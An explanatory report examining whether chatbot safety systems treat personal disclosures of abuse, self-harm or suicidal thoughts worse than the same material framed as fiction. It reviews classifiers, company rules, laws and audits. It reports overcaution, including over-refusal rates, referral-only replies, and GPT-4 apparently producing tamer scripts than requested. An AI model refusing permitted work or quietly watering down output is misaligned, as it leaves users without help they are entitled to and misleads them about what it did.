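# Why AI safety systems can treat real disclosures of harm worse than fiction

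## What is being compared, and what counts as worse treatment

People tell chatbots about being abused, hurting themselves and wanting to die. More than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The companies that run chatbots and social platforms handle such messages with safety systems that combine trained models, filters and human reviewers. The question is whether those systems treat a person's true account worse than the same material presented as fiction.

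Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that an uncle hurt her when she was eleven, that her mother did not believe her, and that she has told nobody since. She asks whether it makes sense that she still dreams about it. The next day she sends the same message with "my character Anna" in place of "I". The chatbot might answer the first message with little more than a helpline number and the second with a full page on how childhood harm can affect adults, or its two replies might hardly differ.

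The first message is a disclosure, meaning a person's statement that they have suffered harm, are suffering it or may harm themselves. The second uses fictional framing, which covers both invented characters and disguised real experience. A chatbot cannot check whether Anna is invented, so researchers can compare only two ways of presenting an account, not true accounts with invented ones.

### The layers that act on a message

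A moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text by category of harm, may read the message before the chatbot answers. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which scores the text for each category, including self-harm, sexual content and violence, and flags it if any score passes a threshold. The classifier does not indicate which words raised the score. An account of childhood abuse could pass the threshold whether the victim is the user or Anna. The flag may lead to a block, a notice or nothing, depending on the product.

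The model's trained behaviour comes next. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of its chatbot, Claude, with a system prompt and reinforcement learning. The system prompt gives Claude standing instructions before a conversation starts, and reinforcement learning rewards it during training for replies that Anthropic considers appropriate. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with empathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

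Another classifier may then check the reply. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training, with stricter protections for minors and logged-out users. It has acknowledged that some content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity.

Some safety measures are built into the product around the model. The mildest is a banner with helpline numbers. Anthropic's banner appears when a classifier detects possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan), and its published protocol extends the banner to fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm, so a suicidal character is meant to trigger the same notice as a suicidal user. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem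 at length before replying. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that the model can use in a later conversation, so a user's disclosure could in principle change how the model later answers a question about a novel.

Some measures alert someone the user knows. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would notify parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its assistant. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional scheme that lets users name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, and the contact receives a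 short message that includes none of the chat.

Worse treatment can also include account penalties. In August 2025 OpenAI described a team of reviewers who could ban users for planning to harm others, and said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. A disclosure can also lead to the loss of an account for a reason unrelated to its subject. Anthropic requires users to be adults and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so a fifteen-year-old who mentions their age while describing abuse risks losing access. Writing about a fifteen-year-old character doesn't carry the same risk, because the character's age isn't evidence of the writer's.

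Social platforms can also remove a post, or leave it up and show it to fewer people, in which case its author may never find out.

Users usually see only the final result, so they may not be able to tell whether the model's training or a filter caused a missing reply. Researchers who test one layer by itself, as Kim and colleagues did with classifiers, learn what that layer flags but not how a finished product would respond to the same words.

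### What "worse" can mean

A refusal is a reply that declines to engage with what the user said or asked. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any reply that fails to engage in the way the context led the user to expect. Its interviewees distinguished "hard" refusals, which say flatly that the system cannot help, from "soft" ones, which change the subject. One interviewee preferred hard refusals because she at least knew what had happened.

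A referral-only reply gives a hotline or advises professional help instead of engaging with the person. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, call this deferral. They count a referral as deferral only when it replaces a substantive answer, so an attentive reply that ends with a helpline number does not qualify.

A reply that engages with a disclosure can still do harm by being inaccurate or judgmental. Goel and colleagues score replies on 29 yes-or-no items under five headings: inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical affirmation, and unwarranted certainty ("epistemic arrogance"). These problems need to be measured separately from refusal because some of the models they tested refused less often but gave riskier replies after receiving a label marking a post as suicidal.

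Removing a post or banning an account is easier to recognise as worse treatment than unwanted escalation, which depends on who finds out and whether the person agreed to it. One interviewee in Tang and colleagues' study avoided 988, the American crisis line, partly for fear that police would turn up for a welfare check. Messaging a friend whom the user chose months earlier also differs from alerting a teenager's parent, who may be the person the teenager is afraid of.

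A hotline notice only sometimes counts as worse treatment. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system produces the notice, that users can dismiss it, and that using or ignoring the resources doesn't affect their account. The company says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. People react to such offers very differently. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right. Another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor. So if the woman in the example gets a helpline number with her answer and Anna's author gets only the answer, the woman may well have been treated better. A study that only counts hotline numbers can't determine which of them was.

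### False alarms and missed cases

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which is a request to stop a computer program. A classifier makes the equivalent error, a false positive, when it flags a harmless item as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags.

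Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a deployment in which a language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicidal ideation or self-injury. At first, one positive reading out of four was enough to send a conversation to a clinician. That produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team raised the requirement to three. A stricter rule like this saves reviewers' time but may miss people at risk.

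A chatbot that refuses many harmless messages is not necessarily better at refusing harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless prompts in one benchmark and still complied harmfully with about 12% of toxic ones. These were general safety prompts, not disclosures of abuse or suicidal thoughts, but the result still counts against excusing every refusal of a harmless message as necessary for safety.

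### Three separate claims

The complaint that safety systems punish honesty contains three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The claim that AI safety systems treat real disclosures of harm worse than fiction needs to specify an outcome, such as refusals or alerts, because a system might refuse disclosures less often than stories and still send more alerts about them.

**The person's risk does not justify the difference.** OpenAI points out that a request which looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after signs of distress. A chatbot may therefore be right to withhold from a suicidal user a dangerous detail that it would give a novelist. This is a serious argument, but it covers only the dangerous detail, and risk seems a poor reason for not listening to the rest of what the person says. Goel and colleagues write that firm limits on self-harm instructions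 need not extend to the disclosure around them, and OpenAI's own stated approach is to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond cautiously where it safely can.

Tests on models cannot show that people respond to bad replies by disguising real needs as fiction. That takes evidence about people, ideally the same people before and after a bad reply. Someone may choose a story out of shame or a wish for privacy before any system has refused them. Systems may also steer users towards fiction. An interviewee in Tang and colleagues' study asked about a prayer ritual and found it insulting when the system offered to talk about fiction instead. This example doesn't show someone hiding a need behind fiction.

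### The matched comparison

A matched comparison keeps the facts and the request the same and changes only the framing. With two framings and two kinds of request there are four cases:

| | Wish to be heard | Request for dangerous information |
|---|---|---|
| **Own account** | "This happened to me. Does it make sense that I still dream about it?" | The same account, followed by a question whose answer could help someone do harm |
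| **Story** | "This happened to my character Anna. Does it make sense that she still dreams about it?" | The same backstory, followed by the same question, for the plot |

Comparing cells within a column isolates the effect of framing, and comparing cells within a row isolates the effect of the request. Comparing diagonally, between a person who wants to be heard and a writer who wants dangerous information, is misleading because both the framing and the request change. If a chatbot gives the person only a helpline number and gives the writer everything they asked for, both responses are failures, but the two cases don't show whether the word "I" made any difference. The person in distress might have received only the number even if they had written about Anna instead of themselves.

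Average refusal rates can also confuse the effect of framing with the effect of what people are asking for. Suppose a model refuses 5% of messages from people who only want to be heard and 80% of requests for dangerous information, whether the message is framed as a personal account or as fiction. It receives 100 personal accounts, 90 from people who only want to be heard, and 100 stories, 50 from people who only want to be heard. The rest are requests for dangerous information. The model will refuse 12.5% of the personal accounts and 42.5% of the stories, so it will look biased against fiction.

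Al Hasan and Biswas faced this problem when they compared refusals across demographic groups, because some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts. They corrected for it by multiplying a group's refusal rate for each kind of prompt by that kind's share of the whole sample, then adding up the results. For the imaginary model, where 70% of all messages ask only to be heard, the corrected refusal rate is 27.5% for both framings, so the apparent bias disappears.

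Researchers have already used matched designs to study related questions. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) uses 653 groups of prompts, each with a basic version and five reframings, such as a formal record or a request for supportive advice. The framing changed how far the models read emotional problems into an ambiguous message. The study used fairly small models, left out explicit crisis language and had no fictional version, so its method is more applicable here than its results.

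The choice of control also matters, because a model may respond differently to any personal information, not just to a sensitive disclosure. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models multi-step tasks with no biography, with a short biography, or with that biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 62.3% with no biography to 55.7% with the ordinary one and 51.9% with the added sentence, so over half of the drop came from including a biography at all. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, although the effects of the disclosure were modest and not uniformly reliable. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), which tests identity and distress, controls for the effect of personal information by adding "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher" to the same post that it tests with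 "I'm gay" or "I'm disabled".

A useful control for comparing disclosure with fiction would be a true account about somebody else, such as "This happened to my friend." The events are still real, but they didn't happen to the user. If a chatbot answers the friend version as it answers Anna's, it treats disclosure differently because the user is the one who was hurt, not because the events are real.

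## What company rules and laws say about real crises and stories

Some of the rules that govern chatbots depend on whether users are speaking about themselves. One of OpenAI's moderation categories applies when a speaker describes their own current or intended self-harm, and laws in California and New York require a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Other rules, including Anthropic's for its helpline banner, also cover stories. Most of these rules call for companies to do something extra when a person discloses self-harm or suicidal thoughts. But a 2025 statement about teenagers by OpenAI's chief executive and a reporting clause in the California law come close to telling chatbots to stop talking about the subject.

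A chatbot may not behave as a company's rules or a legislature's laws intend. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect its latest rules for them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Classifier categories

OpenAI gives developers a free moderation model that scores text and images for 13 kinds of harmful content, three of which concern self-harm. OpenAI defines the general self-harm category as content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The "self-harm/intent" category covers content in which "the speaker expresses that they are engaging or intend to engage" in it, and "self-harm/instructions" covers encouragement to self-harm and advice on how to do it. The model gives each category its own score between 0 and 1 and can flag one message in several categories.

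Read literally, the definitions would sort four sentences like this:

| Sentence | General self-harm | Self-harm/intent |
|---|---|---|
| "I have started hurting myself again." | Yes | Yes |
| "My character Anna has started hurting herself again." | Yes | No |
| "I hurt myself when I was fifteen, but I stopped." | Yes | No |
| "'I have started hurting myself again,' Anna told him." | Yes | Unclear |

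The last sentence is unclear because the definition does not say whether "the speaker" is the user or a character. The classifier has only the text, so it treats the first person as a sign of a real crisis. Someone who writes about their own self-harm as Anna's therefore avoids the intent category, and a novelist who writes in Anna's voice may fall into it.

A trained classifier does not follow its definitions exactly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores of 0.841 for the general category, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions, on a scale where 1 means some threshold catches every harmful item with no false positives. OpenAI did not report separate scores for stories and personal accounts.

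Developers decide how to respond to a flag. They can filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or intervene with the account that submitted it. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. One developer could therefore use the intent category to show a helpline number, while another could use it to end the conversation. OpenAI also warns that a refusal or another careful reply can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A developer who blocked every flagged reply might block a kind answer because it repeated what the user had said.

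Meta's Llama Guard, a family of moderation models that anyone can download, handles stated intent differently. Llama Guard 3 has a single category for suicide and self-harm, which covers content that encourages, enables or endorses it, and a plain statement of distress does none of those things. Meta's 2023 guidelines for the first version did mention users who express an intent to harm themselves, but the violation was a chatbot's failure to connect them with health resources, not the user's statement.

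Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also has a single self-harm category, which it grades by severity. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, developers can use the full scale or a trimmed one with the values 0, 2, 4 and 6. But severe content doesn't always mean that a person is in danger. A vivid scene in a novel could score higher than a user's quiet remark that they don't want to be here any more.

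None of the three products has a category for having been a victim. The message from the woman whose uncle hurt her might trigger OpenAI's "violence" category, which covers depictions of physical injury. Anna's story might too, since the category has no exemption for fiction. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a reference point outsiders can use to understand and criticise the company's choices. The revision of 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose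 for themselves, and acting with care.

According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Both are reasons for a model to answer a suicidal user differently from a novelist, but not to engage less with what the suicidal user is feeling.

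The revised Spec also has a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and summarised the advice as using a person's history to adjust, without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request. According to another passage, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency.

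Suppose a user talked last week about wanting to die and today asks for help with a scene in which Anna says goodbye to her sister. The history is a good reason to be careful and perhaps to ask how the user is doing. But if the model silently treated Anna as the user and refused to help for that reason, it would be doing what the Spec warns against. This would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

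Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the old wording is still a useful guide to OpenAI's thinking. Under the February 2025 version, a model should respond supportively to a user with thoughts of suicide or self-harm and encourage them to seek more help, without changing the subject or disengaging. A reply that only refers the user elsewhere would break that rule.

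The October 2025 version also accepted that framing can change an answer. In OpenAI's (2025) example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but can tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could ask the shopkeeper's question. OpenAI called this "not ideal". It held users responsible for misusing such answers and warned that it might act against their accounts. Whatever the framing, the model was not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, even for informational or historical purposes.

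OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the model should not provide instructions for suicide by default. But if an adult wants help with a story that depicts a suicide, he wrote, "the model should help with that request."

Altman's two cases differ in what the user wants as well as in the framing, since one user asks for instructions and the other for a story. They therefore don't prove that fiction gets better treatment than disclosure. A story can depict a suicide without explaining how to carry one out, and Altman did not write that the story could include the instructions. He also did not compare the novelist with an adult who discloses suicidal thoughts and only wants to talk.

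Altman proposed different rules for teenagers. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them, "even in a creative writing setting". If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact their parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. A teenager writing about Anna would lose help with the story, while one writing about themselves could also lose the conversation, and their parents might find out. Read literally, this is the clearest case in OpenAI's published rules of disclosure being treated worse than fiction, although contacting a parent may also save a life.

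OpenAI's later rules for teenagers are milder. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published three months after Altman's statement, asks the model to take extra care "when discussing" self-harm and suicide, which implies that it can still discuss them with teenagers. As a conversation becomes riskier, the model should apply stronger guardrails, suggest safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek offline support from people they trust. If the risk is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. It should also treat teenagers "like teens", without condescension.

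Some of these restrictions for teenagers apply even to fictional prompts, including the ban on first-person romantic or sexual role-play listed in ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. OpenAI also applies the teenage rules to anyone whose age it is unsure of until that person verifies it, so an adult novelist might face the same restrictions.

OpenAI describes all of this as intended behaviour. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas during tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

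### Anthropic's banner and constitution

Under Anthropic's protocol, the detection system behind its helpline banner looks for users' own suicidal thoughts, fiction about suicide, and requests for advice on helping somebody else in distress. Any of these can bring up the same helplines.

A user only has to be possibly expressing suicidal thoughts to trigger the banner, whereas a story must have suicide or self-harm as a significant theme. A single dark sentence about oneself could therefore trigger it when the same sentence from a minor character in a long novel would not. An unnecessary banner does little harm. Anthropic does not show it again for about two hours, and the banner offers a short digital safety plan as well as helplines.

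Claude's reply may still treat real crises and stories differently, even when the banner treats them the same. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, which runs a directory of crisis helplines, on how models should respond to self-harm. The company wanted nuance in Claude's answers "rather than having Claude refuse to engage completely". When Anthropic's classifiers detect a breach of its rules, they can also add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying at all. The company's example of steering concerns spam and malware, not people in distress. It may also warn or ban users after investigating patterns of violations.

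Anthropic has published results for its Claude 4.5 models, which it tested in late 2025, and for the older Opus 4.1:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusals of harmless single requests | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0% | 0% |
| Appropriate replies across longer conversations | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
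| Appropriate replies when taking over a real conversation part-way | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |

In the last test, Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and some were poor. Because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already, the test measures how well it recovers from a bad start. Anthropic ran all four tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so the finished product might do better or worse.

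These figures are evidence against the idea that Claude refuses anything that mentions suicide, but they don't measure whether it treats a disclosure worse than a story. The messages with clear risk include requests for methods from people in crisis, where withholding information is part of a good reply. The harmless requests concern topics such as research on suicide prevention. Anthropic grouped fiction with indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous messages. It reported no score for that group, and a single score would have combined the two kinds of message that need comparing. The gap between single messages and longer conversations may also matter to people who disclose, since few of them will describe their whole situation in one message.

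Anthropic also trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version lists refusing to engage with hypotheticals or fiction as one of the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. But if a writer wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude still has to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to do harm.

The constitution warns just as strongly against needless caveats and lectures. It lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. The woman in the example could therefore turn off a standard referral and keep talking. Someone with suicidal thoughts could not do the same, and Claude should point people to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it has given other instructions.

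### Childhood sexual abuse

Rules about suicide give little guidance on how to handle an adult's description of being sexually abused as a child. Such disclosures fall under much stricter rules, which companies wrote to prevent the sexualisation of children.

OpenAI's moderation model has a category for sexual content that includes anyone under 18, with no exception for survivors. Its general category for sexual content covers only content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. An account of abuse would fall under the category for minors if any description of a sexual act counts as sexual content, but not if the content must be meant to arouse. Llama Guard 3's category for child sexual exploitation includes content that describes the sexual abuse of children, which on its face would cover a survivor's account as well as an abuser's fantasy.

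Of these documents, only the October 2025 Model Spec explicitly makes room for survivors' accounts. OpenAI prohibited sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", but allowed the model to discuss the subject without graphic detail in education and in "personal harm anecdotes", such as accounts of rape or abuse. The model could also write some fiction on the subject. In OpenAI's example, it refuses to write a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher but offers one about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

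The exception has limits that could hurt survivors. OpenAI asked for a "factual tone" in these conversations, which suits a lesson better than it suits someone describing their own abuse. The rule also covered edits to text that the user had supplied. A woman could discuss her uncle's abuse with ChatGPT, but if she pasted in a detailed statement for the police and asked for help with the grammar, a strict reading would require the model to refuse. The same Spec allowed the model to edit user-supplied text containing most other restricted material, such as sensitive personal data.

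A strong argument for a ban that covers fiction is that anyone could otherwise get round the rule by calling something a story. Exceptions for real accounts are risky for the same reason, since anyone can claim to be a survivor. OpenAI's compromise is based on how graphic the text is, which a model can judge even though it can't tell whether the account is true.

### Laws on suicidal users

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. It must include a notice referring users who express any of these to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details online.

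New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer that user to a crisis service.

In both states, the duty to refer depends on what the user expresses. Neither law exempts fiction or makes it a trigger, so it is arguable whether someone who types "I can't go on" as a line for Anna has expressed suicidal ideation. The California law excludes chatbots inside video games, but only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health and self-harm. A cautious operator has good reason to show helplines for fiction as well, as Anthropic does. Neither law requires a referral when a user discloses childhood abuse without mentioning suicide or self-harm.

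The duty to prevent suicide-related content, by contrast, applies to what the chatbot produces. Taken literally, it could restrict a tragic short story as much as a reply to a person in crisis. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. That could mean only responses that encourage suicide, or almost any conversation about it, including a sympathetic one. Because operators must report the number of referrals but not whether users felt heard, a cautious operator could satisfy the letter of the law by having the chatbot give a helpline number and say nothing else.

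### The case for treating disclosure differently

Companies defend the distinction between real crises and stories mainly by pointing out that a real user could die. Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve the kind of privacy people have with doctors and lawyers, but lists threats to someone's life among the few exceptions that might justify human review. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. Mistaking a story for a real crisis also does much less harm than missing a real one. A novelist who receives a helpline number loses a few seconds, while a suicidal person who receives none may lose a chance of help.

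A disclosure can also make a company legally responsible. Once a user has told a chatbot that they want to die, the company can hardly argue that it had no warning, and California's law lets people harmed by violations sue for damages. Lawsuits over users' deaths add to the pressure. OpenAI acknowledges that its own interests are at stake. The goals in its Model Spec include preventing serious harm to users and keeping the company's "license to operate".

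These are good reasons to act when a person discloses a risk to their life, but weaker reasons to stop talking to that person. A banner can appear beside a full reply, and a reviewer can read a conversation while it continues. Anthropic's protocol cites crisis intervention approaches in which reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard are critical to stabilising them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* likewise combines "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" with guidance towards friends, family or professionals. By both companies' own accounts, then, a reply that gives only a hotline number is incomplete.

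A chatbot that keeps talking has more chances to say something harmful, and Anthropic's models scored lower across long conversations than on single messages. A company that doesn't trust its model may reasonably prefer a short, safe answer until the model improves. But this argument is about the quality of the model, and it would also apply to long, increasingly dark role-play.

The argument from danger is also much weaker for many people who disclose past abuse. An adult who describes being abused by an uncle decades ago may be in no danger now and may not want to harm herself. Some survivors are at risk, so a chatbot has reason to watch for signs of risk and perhaps ask about it. Without such signs, it has little reason to give her a shorter answer than it would give Anna's author.

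## Audits of moderation software: therapy sessions, television scripts and accounts of racism

Researchers can test a moderation classifier more easily than a finished chatbot, because they can run thousands of texts through it and count the flags. In two audits, OpenAI's classifier flagged hardly any counselling sessions but most television scripts, the opposite of what we would expect if it treated real disclosures worse than fiction. But in a third audit, several companies' software flagged posts about racism more often than posts about other bad experiences. The most likely reason is that people who describe abuse often have to repeat the abuser's words. This could affect a survivor writing to a chatbot as much as someone posting on a neighbourhood forum.

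### Counselling sessions

Kim and colleagues suspected that moderation software would make chatbots poor therapists, since clients need to talk about the subjects it screens for. They ran 258 counselling transcripts, which they describe as real-life sessions, through OpenAI's moderation model, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. They counted a transcript as flagged if any part of it triggered any category. The software sometimes gives different results for the same text, so they ran each transcript five times and used the majority result.

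OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the transcripts, or about five of them, and ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Llama Guard flagged 28%, but about 90% of its flags came from a category called "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors often make suggestions, so this category catches ordinary counselling. Without it, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3% of the transcripts, similar to the other two.

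Most of Llama Guard's flags were therefore probably for what the counsellor said, which corresponds to a chatbot's reply. A user could describe years of abuse without being flagged and still have the chatbot's answer blocked because it contained advice. To the user, this would look like a refusal to discuss the abuse.

These results count against the claim that moderation software flags painful conversations indiscriminately. They are less informative about the most sensitive disclosures, because Kim and colleagues do not report how many clients mentioned suicide, self-harm or abuse. Five flags would be very few if 100 clients did, but if only ten did, they could mean that the software flagged half of those clients' conversations. In the one flagged conversation the paper quotes, a client talks about being angry and pushing her sister out of the way.

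### What the human labels measured

Kim and colleagues also compared the flags with human judgments. OpenAI's model caught 9% of the items that humans judged harmful, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. They conclude that such software misses harm in conversations about mental health and is not ready for that setting. Whether this matters to someone who discloses self-harm depends on what the humans labelled as harmful, which the paper describes in two different ways.

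According to the methods section, two of the authors labelled whole transcripts using OpenAI's categories, such as self-harm, violence and harassment. They first labelled the same 25 transcripts and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), then split the other 233 between them. Under these categories, a transcript the classifier missed could be one in which a client talks about hurting herself. Someone who only wants to talk might be glad that nothing interrupts the conversation. But if a product relies on the classifier to show a helpline or alert a reviewer, the product will do neither when the classifier misses something.

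According to the results section, the labels mark therapists' replies that were toxic or inappropriate. If so, a missed item is a counsellor's bad reply, and low recall is not evidence of how the software treats clients' disclosures. Low recall would also not be very surprising, because the counsellors in the 104 transcripts rated as low quality mainly gave directives or potentially harmful advice, and OpenAI's model has no category for bad counselling.

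The paper's figures suggest that the flag rates and recall scores come from different sets of items. Kim and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a classifier leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. OpenAI's model scored 0.526 with a recall of 0.086, which means it flagged 8.6% of harmful items and 3.4% of harmless ones. Its overall flag rate should lie between those figures, but the reported rate is 2%. Llama Guard's should lie between 32% and 35%, but the reported rate is 28%. Perhaps the researchers counted flags per transcript and measured recall on individual replies. The low flag rates still stand, because they don't depend on the human labels.

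The team also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to recognise harmful replies from counsellors. It caught 51% of the replies labelled harmful, more than any of the three products, but by the same calculation it wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. A company that used it to block replies would catch more bad advice but also interrupt many more good conversations.

### Television scripts

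In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) describe how ChatGPT frequently refused their requests in 2023 for scripts based on existing television shows, even though the scripts were fiction. To find out how common the problem was, they collected 81 real scripts from popular American series and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, write almost 10,000 scripts from episode summaries.

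OpenAI's moderation model flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of those generated by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those by GPT-4, mostly for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, a rating that warns parents only about younger children. The gap between real and generated scripts doesn't show that the model was more likely to flag human writing of the same length, because the real scripts averaged 11,728 words and the generated ones 576, so the real scripts had many more scenes that could trigger a flag.

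In late 2023, Mahomed and colleagues saw ChatGPT respond to flagged text with either an orange warning or a red notice that hid the text. Both could happen to users' messages as well as to ChatGPT's replies, although ChatGPT still answered flagged messages. Someone who wrote an account of abuse might therefore have seen their message disappear and a reply appear below it.

GPT-4 also seems to have toned down some stories before the moderation model saw them. When Mahomed and colleagues gave it detailed, scene-by-scene summaries, the resulting scripts drew fewer flags than the summaries. The researchers suspect GPT-4 was not faithfully producing the episodes they had asked for, and some scripts contained apologies for being unable to write explicit material. A study that counts only flags or outright refusals would miss cases where a writer gets a tamer story than they requested.

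In the audit, episode summaries tagged for suicide or mental illness scored very high for violence, but those tagged for suicide scored well below the threshold for a self-harm flag. Few episodes had these tags, so the pattern may not hold more widely. It does suggest that a story about suicide could be flagged for violence, a category unrelated to concern for the writer.

Chatbots sometimes seem to respond to writers as if they were in crisis. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, one participant complained that a model would not produce dark material "because it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide." The comedian was guessing at the reason, and the model may simply have been avoiding the subject. If the guess is right, the system refused to help with fiction because it treated the request as a disclosure.

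These findings all come from older software. Mahomed and colleagues tested a version of the moderation model that OpenAI replaced within weeks of the audit, and their early checks of the next version found major changes. The audit also included no personal accounts, so it can't show whether the model would have flagged a memoir more or less often than a script with the same violence.

### Accounts of racism

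Better evidence that moderation can penalise true accounts comes from social media. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts on a platform for neighbours. When users described being targets of racism, five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged their posts as toxic. The algorithms came from major online platforms and included the latest large language models at the time. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

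Lee's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, reports closely related research with access to millions of posts. It compares disclosures of racial discrimination with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. A post about a stolen parcel would be an example of the second kind. Both kinds of post are personal, unhappy and presumably true, so none of those features can explain the extra flags on posts about discrimination. The explanation must lie in racism as a subject or in how people write about it.

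That control suits a study of racial bias, but it leaves out fiction. The result might even be evidence against a general penalty for honesty, because people who wrote about other bad experiences were also telling the truth about themselves and were flagged less often. A disproportionate flag rate can also be low. An algorithm could flag accounts of racism twice as often as other complaints and still let most of both through, which would fit the low rates Kim and colleagues found in counselling.

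Lee and colleagues then ran an experiment to test how this treatment affects bystanders. Seeing such posts suppressed made Black Americans think less well of the community and of their own place in it. In the thesis, people who saw it happen to someone else also felt more alienated from the platform. Conversations with chatbots are usually private, so a bad reply is less likely to discourage anyone except the person who receives it. People who feel unwelcome might plausibly stop writing about racism or disguise the subject, but the experiment does not establish that anyone did either.

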